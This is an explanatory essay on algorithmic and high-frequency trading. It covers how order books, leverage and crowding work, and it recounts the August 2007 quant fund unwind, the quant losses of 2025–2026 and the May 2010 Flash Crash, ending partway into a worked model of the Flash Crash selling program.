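# Algorithmic and high-frequency trading as an ecology of competing automated strategies

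## How automated markets work and what kinds of strategy compete in them

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, futures, currencies and other assets. The programs set the timing, price and size of orders with little or no human involvement. High-frequency trading is its fastest form, in which firms trade very often, hold little inventory and depend on speed. Both grew over the last twenty-odd years, after trading platforms opened interfaces that let traders' programs connect directly to the exchange's system. Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, identify those interfaces as the catalyst.

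A strategy is a rule for when to buy and sell, usually run by a program. Many strategies compete in the same markets, and the profits of each depend on what the others do. Trading therefore also interests people who care little about finance but want to know whether automated systems competing for the same money become fragile together, whether competition erodes safety margins, and whether emergency brakes help. Several well-documented market breakdowns bear on these questions, and understanding them takes some knowledge of how automated markets work.

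### The order book

Most markets today run on an electronic order book, according to *The Ecology of Financial Markets* (2018), a textbook chapter. This is a list of the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A trader willing to wait for a chosen price posts a limit order, which stays in the book until someone accepts it or the trader cancels it. A trader who wants to deal at once sends a market order, which trades against the best offers already waiting. According to *More statistical properties of order books and price impact*, the two types differ only in price. A buy order below the lowest selling price joins the book, and one at or above that price trades immediately.

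Here is an invented book for one company's shares.

| Offers to buy | Shares | Offers to sell | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | $10.02 | 400 |
| $9.99 | 500 | $10.03 | 600 |
| $9.98 | 400 | $10.05 | 500 |
| $9.95 | 800 | $10.08 | 900 |
| $9.90 | 2,000 | $10.10 | 1,500 |

Suppose a fund sends a market order to sell 1,500 shares. The buyer offering the highest price, $10.00, takes only 300. The next 500 sell at $9.99, the next 400 at $9.98, and the last 300 at $9.95. Traders say that this order "walks the book", a phrase that *Non-average price impact in order-driven markets* (2021) uses for any market order larger than the quantity available at the best price. The fund collects $14,972, which is $28 less than 1,500 shares would have fetched at $10.00. The highest remaining offer to buy is now $9.95, five cents lower than before, although no news about the company has arrived. This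 drop is the order's price impact, the price change that the order itself causes.

Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. If every quantity on the buying side of the example were halved, the same sell order would use up four price levels and part of the fifth. The best offer to buy would fall to $9.90, twice the earlier drop, and the shortfall would grow from $28 to $76.50. Real markets show the same pattern, and *The Price Impact of Order Book Events* (2010) cites several studies in which thin order books go with large price changes.

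A real sale usually moves the price less than this arithmetic implies. *Order book approach to price impact* finds that the actual impact of market orders rises much more slowly with size than the impact calculated from the average standing book. The difference comes from new limit orders, which arrive as the price moves and absorb part of the sale. In the example, some traders would see $9.98 as a bargain and post new offers to buy. So most of the liquidity a large seller relies on is not in the book when the sale begins. It depends on other traders, now mostly programs, responding as they normally do.

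Limit orders waiting to trade also move prices, because other traders can see from a large offer to sell that someone wants to sell. The survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) reports an estimate that a market order has about four times the impact of a limit order of the same size. The impact of visible limit orders helps to explain why many traders use "iceberg" orders, which display only a fraction of their true size.

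### What the strategies live on

A market maker offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell one at $10.02 at the same time, and keeps the two cents whenever both sides trade. The business needs a steady stream of customers who want to trade immediately and who know no more about the company than the market maker does. If a customer knows that a bad profit report is minutes away and sells at $10.00, the market maker ends up with shares that are about to drop. Market makers' programs therefore revise their offers constantly and can withdraw them when conditions look dangerous, which protects the firm but reduces liquidity for everyone else.

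XTX Markets, a London firm founded in 2015, uses machine learning to forecast prices for thousands of instruments and trades more than $250 billion a day with a little over 250 staff, according to Teleborsa's *XTX Markets balza in testa al trading bilaterale in Europa* (2026). In 2025 the firm also traded €177 billion of European shares directly with clients, 50% more than the year before. Such bilateral trading accounted for 40% of European share volume in 2025, so the public order book is only part of the market.

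An arbitrageur trades on a gap between two prices that should match. For example, the E-mini future and the SPY fund both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When the price of one jumps before the other, a program can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. These gaps last only a few milliseconds, according to Foucault and colleagues. Arbitrage keeps prices in line across markets, but it also spreads disturbances between them just as quickly.

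Statistical strategies rely on weaker regularities. A fund may find that shares which have fallen more than their peers over a few days tend to recover slightly, so it buys several hundred recent losers and sells short several hundred recent winners (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less). Each bet is barely better than a coin toss, so the fund makes a huge number of them and usually borrows to enlarge the total. Funds that pick their holdings by mathematical model are called quantitative or "quant" funds. Foucault and colleagues cite an estimate that quant funds made up 18.6% of actively managed American share funds in 2017, up from 6.1% in 2000.

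Trend followers buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, typically over weeks or months. They profit only if the price keeps moving the same way, and their own orders push it in that direction. Value investors estimate what a company is worth from its earnings and assets, then buy when the price is well below that. Their orders push against a trend, but slowly, because a price can stay wrong for years and an investor who borrowed to bet against it may run out of money before it corrects.

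Execution algorithms carry out trades that somebody else has already decided to make. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, the program splits the order into many small ones to limit the price impact. In the invented book, five sales of 300 shares, with time for new buyers to arrive at $10.00 after each, would save the fund its $28. But the price may fall for some other reason while the program waits. Choosing the pace is a hard optimization problem, and Foucault and colleagues report that some banks already use reinforcement learning for it, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

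A strategy often makes its money by trading with users of another strategy. Execution algorithms trade against the quotes that market makers post, and supply much of the order flow from which market makers earn the bid-ask spread. Some economists model this interdependence by treating strategies as species and the money invested in each as its population.

### Borrowed money and shared positions

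Leverage is the size of a position divided by the investor's own capital. A fund with $10 million of its own that borrows $40 million and buys $50 million of shares has a leverage of five. If the shares rise 4%, the fund gains $2 million, or 20% on its own money. This larger return makes leverage attractive, especially for statistical strategies whose profit per trade is tiny.

If the shares instead fall 4%, the position is worth $48 million, the debt is still $40 million, and the fund's own capital has shrunk to $8 million. Its leverage has risen to six without any new borrowing. If the lender allows no more than five, it issues a margin call, a demand that the fund put in more money or cut the position. The fund can add $1.6 million of capital, or it can sell $8 million of shares and repay debt with the proceeds. Selling under this pressure is called deleveraging, and it happens just after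 the price has dropped, whatever the fund's model predicts about the next move.

Crowding means that many traders hold similar positions, so when one exits, the others lose money. Suppose ten funds like the one above hold the same shares with the same leverage, and the first fund's forced sale pushes the price down by 1%. Each of the other nine loses $500,000, or 5% of its capital, though none of them has traded and the company itself has not changed. If a lender then forces one of the nine to sell, the remaining funds lose more. This cycle requires only ordinary price impact, borrowed money and overlapping holdings, and it can happen without any fund making a mistake by its own standards. Funds keep their positions secret, so each may not know how many others hold the same shares.

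Foucault and colleagues find no evidence so far that machine learning has made quant funds' signals more alike, though many people worry that it will make crowding worse because similar models trained on similar data might produce similar trades. They think the growing variety of data could even make funds less alike. Research on the question has barely begun, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

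### How much of the trading is automated

The broadest recent figure is 60–70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets, from *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues based on a European Central Bank working paper. The article describes all of this trading as "based on machine learning", which is questionable because it credits the figure to Foucault and colleagues, whose chart shows algorithmic market shares, uses a 2018 Goldman Sachs compilation and stops around 2016. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* cites very similar numbers from 2022, 60–73% for American shares and 40–50% for European ones, but those cover algorithmic trading of every kind. It seems most likely that algorithms of some sort do well over half of American share trading, that nobody has published a careful recent count, and that the share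 that uses machine learning is unknown.

Exchanges can measure automated trading better because they see where orders come from. On India's National Stock Exchange, machines that trading firms keep inside the exchange's data centre accounted for a record 43.4% of turnover in the cash market for shares in May 2026, according to *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026). That figure excludes programs running elsewhere. *Algo Trading Now Makes Up 57% of Equity Cash* (2025), a page by the broker Angel One, puts the share for all algorithms at 57% of India's cash share trades and 70% of its derivatives trades.

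Without such labels, researchers must either classify firms or infer automation from behaviour, and the two methods can produce very different estimates. *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, used both on a sample of 100 European stocks in May 2013. Counting only firms whose main business is high-frequency trading gave 24% of the value traded. Counting by how briefly orders stayed in the book gave 43%, according to *ESMA* (2014), a summary by the law firm CMS. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* points out that the first method misses the fast trading desks inside investment banks. The figure in its title is a share of orders rather than of value traded, and is higher because fast traders cancel so many of their orders. Chakrabarty et al., in *Identifying High Frequency Trading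 activity without proprietary data*, use these cancellations to measure high-frequency trading, counting orders that traders cancel or revise within 100 milliseconds.

Estimates of algorithmic trading's share also vary with the definition. European law, as *Algorithmic trading* reproduces it, covers any system that sets an order's timing, price or quantity "with limited or no human intervention". Finextra's *Don't be fooled by statistics*, an opinion piece, objects that hardly any trader works without some small automatic aid, such as a stop order that sells once the price reaches a preset level. A lower estimate comes from the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich, which surveyed European investors' own trading desks and found that algorithms handled about 35% of their volume. That figure leaves out the market makers and arbitrageurs on the other side of the trades, so it does not contradict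 the higher ones.

### Trading as a natural experiment

Trading is among the largest of the few real cases of competition among automated optimizers that researchers can study. The programs act in fractions of a second, so a market can go through a long chain of actions and reactions before a person can read the first price. Rivals copy what works, since employees change firms, academics publish, and anyone can search public prices for patterns. Profit measures every strategy in the same unit and largely determines how much money each one manages next. Exchanges also keep time-stamped records of orders and trades, which regulators can match to individual firms.

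The effects of automation on the American stock market are hard to separate from those of the new rules, new exchanges and cheaper computers that arrived alongside it, and there is no comparable market in which people still do the trading. Foucault and colleagues summarize a large literature in which algorithmic trading is generally associated with better-informed prices and lower total trading costs, but they add that most of it predates the use of machine learning in trading programs. *The Ecology of Financial Markets* calls it unclear whether electronic markets are any less prone to serious problems than the old trading pits.

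The code is also private, so outsiders see orders and have to guess at the rules behind them. When the Dutch markets regulator surveyed proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, the firms reported that between 80% and 100% of their algorithms relied on machine learning. But Foucault and colleagues note that it remained unclear whether the learning only produced forecasts for hand-written trading rules or whether some programs were learning what to do by themselves. The answer is close to the most important fact for anyone comparing trading programs with AI agents.

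Investigators mostly have to infer the causes of a market failure afterward. Transaction records look the same whether a fund sold because its forecast changed or because its lender called in a loan. Investigators can learn some of the reasons by interviewing the firms, but the firms have a stake in the answer. Researchers also focus on the days when something broke and pay much less attention to the thousands of days when similar programs, with similar borrowing and crowding, did no visible harm. Their evidence is therefore a better guide to how a failure can unfold than to how often to expect one.

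## August 2007: many funds holding the same trades

The trouble of August 2007 began in the American mortgage market, although most of the quant funds that lost money had no investments there. By that summer, investors were losing heavily on subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. Two credit funds at the bank Bear Stearns collapsed in June. In July the hedge fund Sowood lost more than half its value and sold its portfolio to a competitor, Citadel. Then, in the week of Monday 6 August, some of the most consistently profitable quant funds lost far more in three days than was plausible under their risk models.

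*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects the losses that the *Wall Street Journal* reported at the time. Renaissance Technologies told investors that a key fund was down 8.7% so far that month. Highbridge Capital Management's Statistical Opportunities Fund had lost 18% by 8 August, and Tykhe Capital's largest fund lost about 20%. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a single week. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row", though under a normal distribution even one such move would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe.

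Most of these funds ran market-neutral portfolios, in which the shares a fund owns and the shares it has sold short are worth the same amount. If the whole market drops 5%, the gain on one side roughly cancels the loss on the other, so a market-wide fall would not explain the funds' losses. The S&P 500 rose 0.62% on Tuesday and 1.44% on Wednesday while the funds were losing money, then fell 2.95% on Thursday, the third bad day. On Friday the index barely moved, and the shares that had gone against the funds reversed most of their moves. Funds that had cut their positions during the week missed part of the recovery.

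### Studying the funds from outside

Amir Khandani was a graduate student at MIT, and Andrew Lo was a finance professor there and chief scientific officer of AlphaSimplex, an investment firm. Because they could not see any fund's positions, loans or trading records, they defined a simple strategy of the kind many quant funds used, calculated from share prices what it would have earned each day since 1995, and used its profits as a gauge of what was happening to the real funds.

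The strategy is contrarian, meaning that each day it buys yesterday's losers and sells short yesterday's winners. One formula sets the size of every position:

w(i, t) = −(1/N) × [R(i, t−1) − R(m, t−1)]

Here w(i, t) is the position in share i on day t, and N is the number of shares. R(i, t−1) is the share's return on the previous day, and R(m, t−1) is that day's average return across all N shares. A share that beat the average gets a negative position, which means a short sale, and positions are larger for shares whose returns were further from the average.

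Suppose there are three shares, and yesterday A rose 6.5%, B rose 0.5% and C fell 1%. The average is 2%. A beat it by 4.5 points, so its weight is −1.5%. B trailed by 1.5 points and gets +0.5%, even though its price went up. C trailed by 3 points and gets +1%. The weights always add up to zero. At a scale of $100 million, the strategy sells short $1.5 million of A and buys $0.5 million of B and $1 million of C.

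If prices bounce back the next day, with A down 1%, B up 0.6% and C up 1.2%, the strategy earns $30,000. If the previous day's moves continue, with A up another 2% and B and C each down 1%, it loses $45,000. Khandani and Lo calculate returns on the capital that American rules require of an ordinary investor, here $1.5 million. They count that as leverage of two, because the long and short positions total $3 million. On that capital, the strategy gains 2% on the good day and loses 3% on the bad day. A firm with leverage of eight would put up only $375,000 for the same positions and lose 12% on the bad day.

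The strategy makes money much as a market maker does, by buying what others are in a hurry to sell and waiting for the price to recover. It loses money when somebody keeps selling the same shares for days, because the price keeps falling. Its losses are therefore a decent indicator of large liquidations. Its returns in August 2007 were as follows.

| Day | S&P 500 | Contrarian strategy, leverage of 2 | Contrarian strategy, leverage of 8 |
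|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 August | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tue 7 August | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wed 8 August | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thu 9 August | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Fri 10 August | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The strategy lost a total of 6.85% over the three losing days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on its 2006 record. Friday's gain was 11.4 standard deviations. Without leverage, the strategy lost only 0.43% over the whole week, so anyone looking only at weekly returns would have noticed nothing unusual. With leverage of eight, it had lost more than a quarter of its capital by Thursday night, a loss similar to those of the worst-hit real funds.

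The simulated losses were also largest among mid-sized companies, where the funds were probably concentrated. Khandani and Lo ran the strategy on ten groups of companies sorted by size. Over the three days it lost 9.33% in the fourth-smallest group and 8.95% in the fifth, but only about 3.5% among the largest companies, and it made a little money every day among the smallest. Big funds trade little in tiny companies, whose shares are hard to buy in quantity, and find few profits in giant ones.

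### Shrinking returns and growing leverage

In 1995 the contrarian strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day before trading costs. Nobody could have earned that in practice, because it required rebalancing 4,781 stocks every day, but the trend is informative. The average fell to 0.57% in 1998, 0.15% in 2006 and 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Over the same years, the assets of market-neutral and other long/short equity funds in one large database grew to more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to calmer markets, better technology and more competition. As funds put more money into trading the same small price reversals, each dollar earns less.

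Managers typically responded by borrowing more, because investors expected the returns they were used to and cautious managers looked worse than their rivals. Khandani and Lo calculate that matching the strategy's 1998 returns would have required leverage of 7.8 in 2006 and almost 9 in 2007, up from 2 in 1998.

These ratios describe a simplified strategy. Most of its simulated profit came from the smallest companies, which Khandani and Lo consider impractical for large funds. In 1998 it earned 2.38% a day on those companies and roughly nothing on the middle size groups. Khandani and Lo say that real funds of this type commonly used leverage between 4 and 10, but they had no industry data on leverage. The direction of the ratios is believable, but their exact values are of little use.

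Low volatility also made the borrowing look prudent. Contrarian trading dampens price swings because it buys what is falling and sells what is rising. This lowered the funds' estimates of their own risk, which justified more leverage. Because their history included no forced sale, the funds could not tell from it how volatile the strategy would become during one.

### The unwind hypothesis

Khandani and Lo's unwind hypothesis starts with one large fund or bank trading desk that needed cash or wanted less risk. It may have held mortgage-related debt alongside a quant share portfolio, and July had been a terrible month for the debt. Firms take several business days after a month ends to value everything they hold, so managers and lenders would have faced the July losses around the first full week of August. Mortgage securities were hard to sell, but shares trade all day, so the firm quickly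 sold its shares.

Closing a market-neutral portfolio means selling the shares the fund owns and buying back the shares it has sold short. The sales push down the prices of the shares it owned, and the purchases push up the prices of the shares it had shorted. An index that contains both kinds hardly moves, but any other fund with similar positions loses on both sides.

Many funds held similar positions, according to Khandani and Lo. The funds' researchers studied the same price histories and found the same patterns, and their managers often used the same commercial risk models from firms such as MSCI Barra. After two days of extreme losses, many of these funds cut their positions before Thursday's opening, either by choice or because they had broken their lenders' limits. These cuts amounted to another round of the same selling, and Thursday's losses were as large as Wednesday's.

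By Thursday evening the sellers had finished, new buyers had noticed how cheap some shares had become, or both. Prices then rebounded. This is the best evidence that hurried selling had pushed them down, because the effect of such selling fades once it stops, whereas bad news about the companies would have kept prices down.

This can happen even if the shared strategy isn't a bad one. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that follow a meaningless rule, owning every share whose identification number is odd and betting against every share whose number is even. If one fund closes its portfolio in a hurry, all the others lose money, and so do ordinary investors who own the shares it is selling.

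### Two unwinds, and market makers who left

A year later, in a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. They built five portfolios, each based on a well-known stock-picking measure. Three are value measures, which compare a company's share price with its book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two are momentum measures, which pick out companies whose share price or earnings have been rising. Each portfolio buys the top tenth of companies on its measure and sells short the bottom tenth.

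If funds that relied on these measures were closing their positions, trading should have been unusually heavy in the shares at both ends of each ranking. For every day, Khandani and Lo therefore fitted this equation across the shares in the S&P 1500 index:

turnover(i) = constant + Σ δ(f) × |D(i, f) − 5.5| + error

Turnover is the number of a company's shares traded that day, divided by the number that exist. D(i, f) is the tenth, from 1 to 10, in which share i falls on measure f, so |D − 5.5| is largest for the shares such a fund would own or sell short. The sum runs over the five measures, and each δ(f) shows how much extra trading went with an extreme ranking on measure f. The equation never explained more than 5% of the differences in turnover between shares before July 2007, but it explained more than 10% in early August. The three value portfolios had also been losing money since the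 start of July, so the unwinding probably began weeks before the famous week in August.

To time the selling more closely, Khandani and Lo simulated a fast market maker. Every five minutes it buys the 10% of shares that fell most in the previous five minutes, sells short the 10% that rose most, and closes the positions five minutes later. It makes small, steady profits until prices start to trend. On Wednesday 1 August the portfolios began to behave strangely at about 10:45 a.m. and were back to normal by about 11:30. On Monday 6 August the selling started when the market opened and lasted until about 1 p.m. That day's losses were heaviest among financial companies. Khandani and Lo read the times off their charts by eye, and describe their account of the events as a set of hypotheses.

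The simulated market maker lost about 0.01% per five-minute round on both 6 and 7 August, then 0.19% per round on 8 August. The unwinding of the five portfolios does not explain this jump, because their shares traded about as heavily earlier in the week, except those in the portfolio built on price momentum. Khandani and Lo suspect that hedge funds which had been acting as market makers stopped or traded much less, so that each sale moved prices further. Unlike the exchanges' official market makers, these funds had no duty to keep trading, and they had probably just lost money two days in a row.

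Liquidity had already thinned in late July. Khandani and Lo estimate that a $5,000 trade on 26 July moved a price as much as a $353,000 trade would have on 2 July. This comparison assumes a logarithmic relation between trade size and price impact and is hard to take literally, but the underlying measure of impact did rise by half. Anyone with enough capital to stay in the market earned high returns. Positions that the daily contrarian strategy took on 8 August and held for five days returned 8.20% at the basic leverage of two, and those taken on 9 August returned 8.96%.

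### How much of this anyone observed

Prices, trading volumes and funds' reported losses are on record, but the forced sale, the seller's identity and motive, and the departure of the market makers are inferences. Khandani and Lo supposed in their first paper that industry insiders already knew what had happened. They withdrew that remark in their second paper because they had come to think that the people directly involved might not have understood what the rest of the market was doing. Their later view seems right, and it applies to most episodes in this subject.

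A rival explanation is mostly the same but does not involve a forced sale. Several managers may each have decided in early August to borrow less because of the state of credit markets, without knowing how many others held the same shares. Khandani and Lo say they cannot distinguish this from a margin call. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because stricter lenders might have reduced the chance of a margin call but would not have stopped prudent managers from selling at the same time.

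Another possibility is that the value portfolios fell for ordinary economic reasons. Shares that look cheap often belong to struggling companies, which do badly when credit dries up. This explanation fits the slow decline in July, but not the surge of trading in shares at both ends of the rankings or the rebound on 10 August.

Khandani and Lo mostly reject the conclusion, drawn by some people, that quantitative investing itself had failed, since the simulated strategy soon resumed its earlier upward path. But they do think the risk models failed, because the models treated risk as external when much of it came from other funds using the same models. They consider it disingenuous to call a strategy successful except for its 25-standard-deviation days.

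Khandani and Lo also cite two analyses, produced by investment banks within weeks, that attribute the losses to coordinated deleveraging. One came from Goldman Sachs's asset-management arm, which found similar losses in Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe. Goldman ran one of the worst-hit funds, so it had some interest in blaming the losses on a crowd of funds.

The weakest part of the case is the comparison with August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily leveraged bond fund, nearly collapsed. Khandani and Lo report that the contrarian strategy showed no sign of stress that month, and conclude that trouble in one market had since become much more likely to spread to another. But their own table shows the strategy losing 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and gaining 6.59% the next day, a bigger rebound than the one in 2007. The loss was small by that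 year's standards and lasted one day, but "no sign" is still too strong a description.

Goldman's analysts thought that there were no obvious warning signs of the crowding and that nobody could have forecast the scale of the deleveraging. Khandani and Lo found several signs that investors could in principle have checked in June 2007. Assets were at a record and the simulated returns were near their low. Different types of hedge fund had begun to move together, with the correlation between multi-strategy and emerging-market funds rising from 7% in the years to 2000 to 52% afterwards. Monthly returns at equity funds had also become more predictable from the month before, which usually means that a fund's holdings are hard to sell. But Khandani and Lo assembled this evidence after the event, and similar readings could have persisted for years without an accident. The signs suggested that a rapid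 exit would cause losses, but not when one would happen.

### The losses of summer 2025 and July 2026

Quant funds lost money again in the summer of 2025, this time through small losses day after day from the start of June to 25 July. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) cites an estimate by Goldman's prime services unit, which lends to hedge funds, that quant share managers lost 4.2% over the period. American shares rose about 8% in the same weeks and set record highs, and managers who pick shares by judgement had no comparable losses.

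Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that Qube's flagship fund lost 4.5% in July but was still up more than 13% for the year. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies suffers another tough month* (2025) reports that two Renaissance funds lost 5.1% and 3.9% in July and were also still up for the year. Quant funds recovered around 30% of the month's losses in the last week of July.

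MSCI, which sells risk models to funds, could not see their positions either, so it worked from prices much as Khandani and Lo had. It found that heavily shorted shares rose strongly, while momentum shares and the shares of profitable companies lagged. Heavily shorted shares rose even more if they had certain other characteristics. Those that were also volatile, for example, rose by more than the two effects added together would predict, so a fund that measured its exposures one at a time would have underestimated its risk. About 84% of the most heavily shorted shares had at least one of the characteristics associated with these extra gains.

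MSCI also publishes a crowding score. One part is the average correlation between the returns of shares at the extremes of a ranking, after removing the effect of the broad market and a few other common influences. If many funds buy and sell the same shares together, those shares should move together for no other visible reason. This correlation fell during June and July for four of the measures involved, which MSCI takes as a sign that some funds were leaving crowded positions. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. MSCI has a product to sell, and the score averages the previous 63 trading days, so it can also fall because an unusual period has dropped out of the window.

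In 2007 some funds lost 20% or 30% within days, whereas in 2025 a typical quant equity manager lost about 4% over eight weeks. In both episodes the market was rising, the losses fell mostly on quant funds, and there was a partial recovery at the end. None of the 2025 reports identifies a large forced sale, which may be why the losses didn't lead to more selling and further losses.

A sharper reversal came in the summer of 2026, in shares that had risen with enthusiasm for AI. Goldman estimated that systematic managers' return for the year fell from 14.4% on 22 June to 10.8%, according to Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (Reuters, 9 July). Hedgeweek's *AI led market reversal hits quant hedge funds as crowded trades unravel* reports that the losses were in heavily owned American and Asian shares, and that borrowing by small investors in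 South Korea amplified the swings there. Many managers responded by cutting leverage, according to Hedgeweek's *Crowded AI trades hit hedge funds as quant and stockpickers cut risk*. Funds also cut leverage in August 2007, but this time there is no sign that doing so set off a comparable spiral.

This reversal offers the best evidence so far that investors can measure crowding in advance. Institutional Investor's *July was month crowded AI trade reversed* reports figures from PivotalPath, a firm that tracks hedge funds. Managers entered July with historically high exposure to momentum shares and crowded trades. A Goldman basket of crowded holdings then fell 10.6%, and PivotalPath's hedge-fund index fell by close to the 9% that its models had projected for a sell-off. The firm predicted the rough size of the loss but not its date, and this is a single success reported by the forecaster itself.

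*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a forced sale in the crowded AI trade by Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had concentrated on chip, memory, data-centre and power companies with leverage of four. By 2026 many other investors held the same shares. The paper calls the case "crowding, observed directly". That description fits the sale, but the paper relies on a market commentator's remark for the effect on other investors. The fund was also making one large bet on a theme, whereas the quant funds of 2007 held hundreds of small positions that were supposed to offset each other.

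### What research on crowding can measure

The simplest way to measure crowding is to count competitors. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compares the simulated record used to sell a strategy with its results after launch. It finds no direct effect on average returns from launching in the same year as many similar strategies. Strategies that launched after an unusually strong run for their type did disappoint more, but that could happen without crowding, because firms like to launch whatever has just done well. The number of launches is also a poor measure of how much money is invested in them.

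Another approach infers crowding from a strategy's fading returns. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) re-examines early results on whether this signal predicts crashes and finds little reliable evidence that it does. Crashes in one reversal strategy, broadly similar to the contrarian one, were 1.84 times as frequent when the signal was high, but the ratio is not statistically significant. For momentum strategies, crashes were much rarer when the signal was high. The same day's return may also have been used to calculate both the signal and the crash it was supposed to predict, which would create a spurious link.

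Simulations avoid the secrecy problem because the researcher knows every position. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates investors who follow AI advisers, and estimates that at the present concentration of suppliers the advisers' views are equivalent to about two independent opinions. Moving from fully independent views to a single supplier did not increase extreme selling across the market as a whole, and if anything reduced it. Shared views mostly shifted money from some shares into others, which crowded individual securities but did not affect the index, much like August 2007. In the simulation, selling across the whole market came from automated programs that acted at the same time, whether or not they agreed about which shares to own. These results may not hold outside the simulation if real advisers trade differently from the simulated ones.

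Nearly all the empirical work, including both of Khandani and Lo's papers and MSCI's score, relies on prices. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) explains the problem with this. Two funds can run different models and still place the same trades, so comparing their code would not reveal the overlap. Comparing returns is better, and the paper works out when the largest shared pattern in share returns will track the crowded trade. But shares also move together because they respond to the same news, and only evidence of who holds what can separate crowding from a common reaction. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* proposes a disclosure regime that would show funds and their lenders how closely a portfolio's risks match everyone else's. By the paper's own account, the regime would not have prevented the 2026 reversal, but Situational Awareness's lenders might have been more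 cautious about offering leverage of four.

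## 6 May 2010: the Flash Crash

Share prices in the United States plunged on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered most of the loss within half an hour, in what soon became known as the Flash Crash. The quant funds' losses in August 2007 had barely shown in the market indexes, but this time the indexes collapsed, and small investors lost money along with professionals. Investigators also had better evidence than Khandani and Lo did, because the futures exchange records which accounts are behind every trade. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, published in September 2010 by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets.

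### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts that day (Mother Jones, 2010). Slides the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month show the S&P 500 down 1.78% for the day at 2:00 p.m. New York time and 4.35% at 2:40.

The crash began in the E-mini, the futures contract that tracks the S&P 500. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones identifies as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge against a fall in the shares it owned. It was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

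High-frequency traders, other short-term traders and some longer-term investors bought many of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs also bought, and hedged by selling SPY shares or the individual stocks in the index, which spread the selling to the stock market. But high-frequency traders hold little inventory, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, competing with the fund's program for the same few buyers.

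High-frequency traders then began buying from and reselling to one another. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but their net holdings rose by only about 200. The CFTC and SEC compared this to a game of hot potato. By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book, less than 1% of the level that morning.

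| New York time | E-mini price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | 1,127.75 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:27 | 1,070.00 | The last buy orders are running out |
| 2:45:28 | 1,056.00 | The exchange stops trading |
| 2:45:33 | 1,056.75 | Trading resumes |
| 3:06:00 | 1,123.75 | The price is almost back to where it started |

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, had a safeguard named Stop Logic that halted trading for five seconds whenever the next trade would have moved the price by more than six index points. At 2:45:28 the next trade would have cut the price by 6.5 points, which triggered the safeguard. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does each morning. Five seconds after the reopening, the price began to climb rapidly.

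The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt and continued as the price rose, selling the other 40,000 by about 2:51.

Some shares reached their worst prices after the futures market had begun to recover. Many market makers in shares had set their programs to stop after unusually large price moves, and their staff then had to check whether the prices were real. Meanwhile, falling prices kept triggering small investors' stop-loss orders, which sold at whatever price was available. Some of these orders could be filled only against "stub quotes", offers to buy at prices such as one cent, which market makers posted to meet their duty to quote and never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

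The exchanges cancelled those 20,000 trades after the market closed. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for $15 got the share back, but one who had sold at $17 did not. The cancellations also hurt some people who had bought during the crash. A trader who bought that share at $15 and resold it at $30 lost the purchase but still had to deliver the share to the new buyer. Traders who expect this treatment have a reason to stay out of the next crash. Regulators began testing trading pauses for individual shares in June, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, and introduced clearer rules for cancelling trades in September.

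### How volume drove the selling

The fund's execution algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Tying sales to volume is usually sensible because a busier market can absorb more. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts around, and the program could not distinguish this trading from the rest.

If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If two fast traders also pass a block of 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times in that minute, the volume rises to 20,000 and the program sells 1,800, although no additional investor wants to own a contract.

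The program's own sales also feed back into the volume. Let S(t) be the number of contracts it sells in minute t, O the unrelated trading each minute, and k the number of times that fast traders resell each contract after buying it from the program. Then:

S(t+1) = 0.09 × [O + (1 + k) × S(t)]

Suppose O is 6,000, close to the E-mini's average pace over the previous three days. The program's sales then level off as follows.

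| Resales of each contract (k) | Program's eventual sales per minute |
|---|---|
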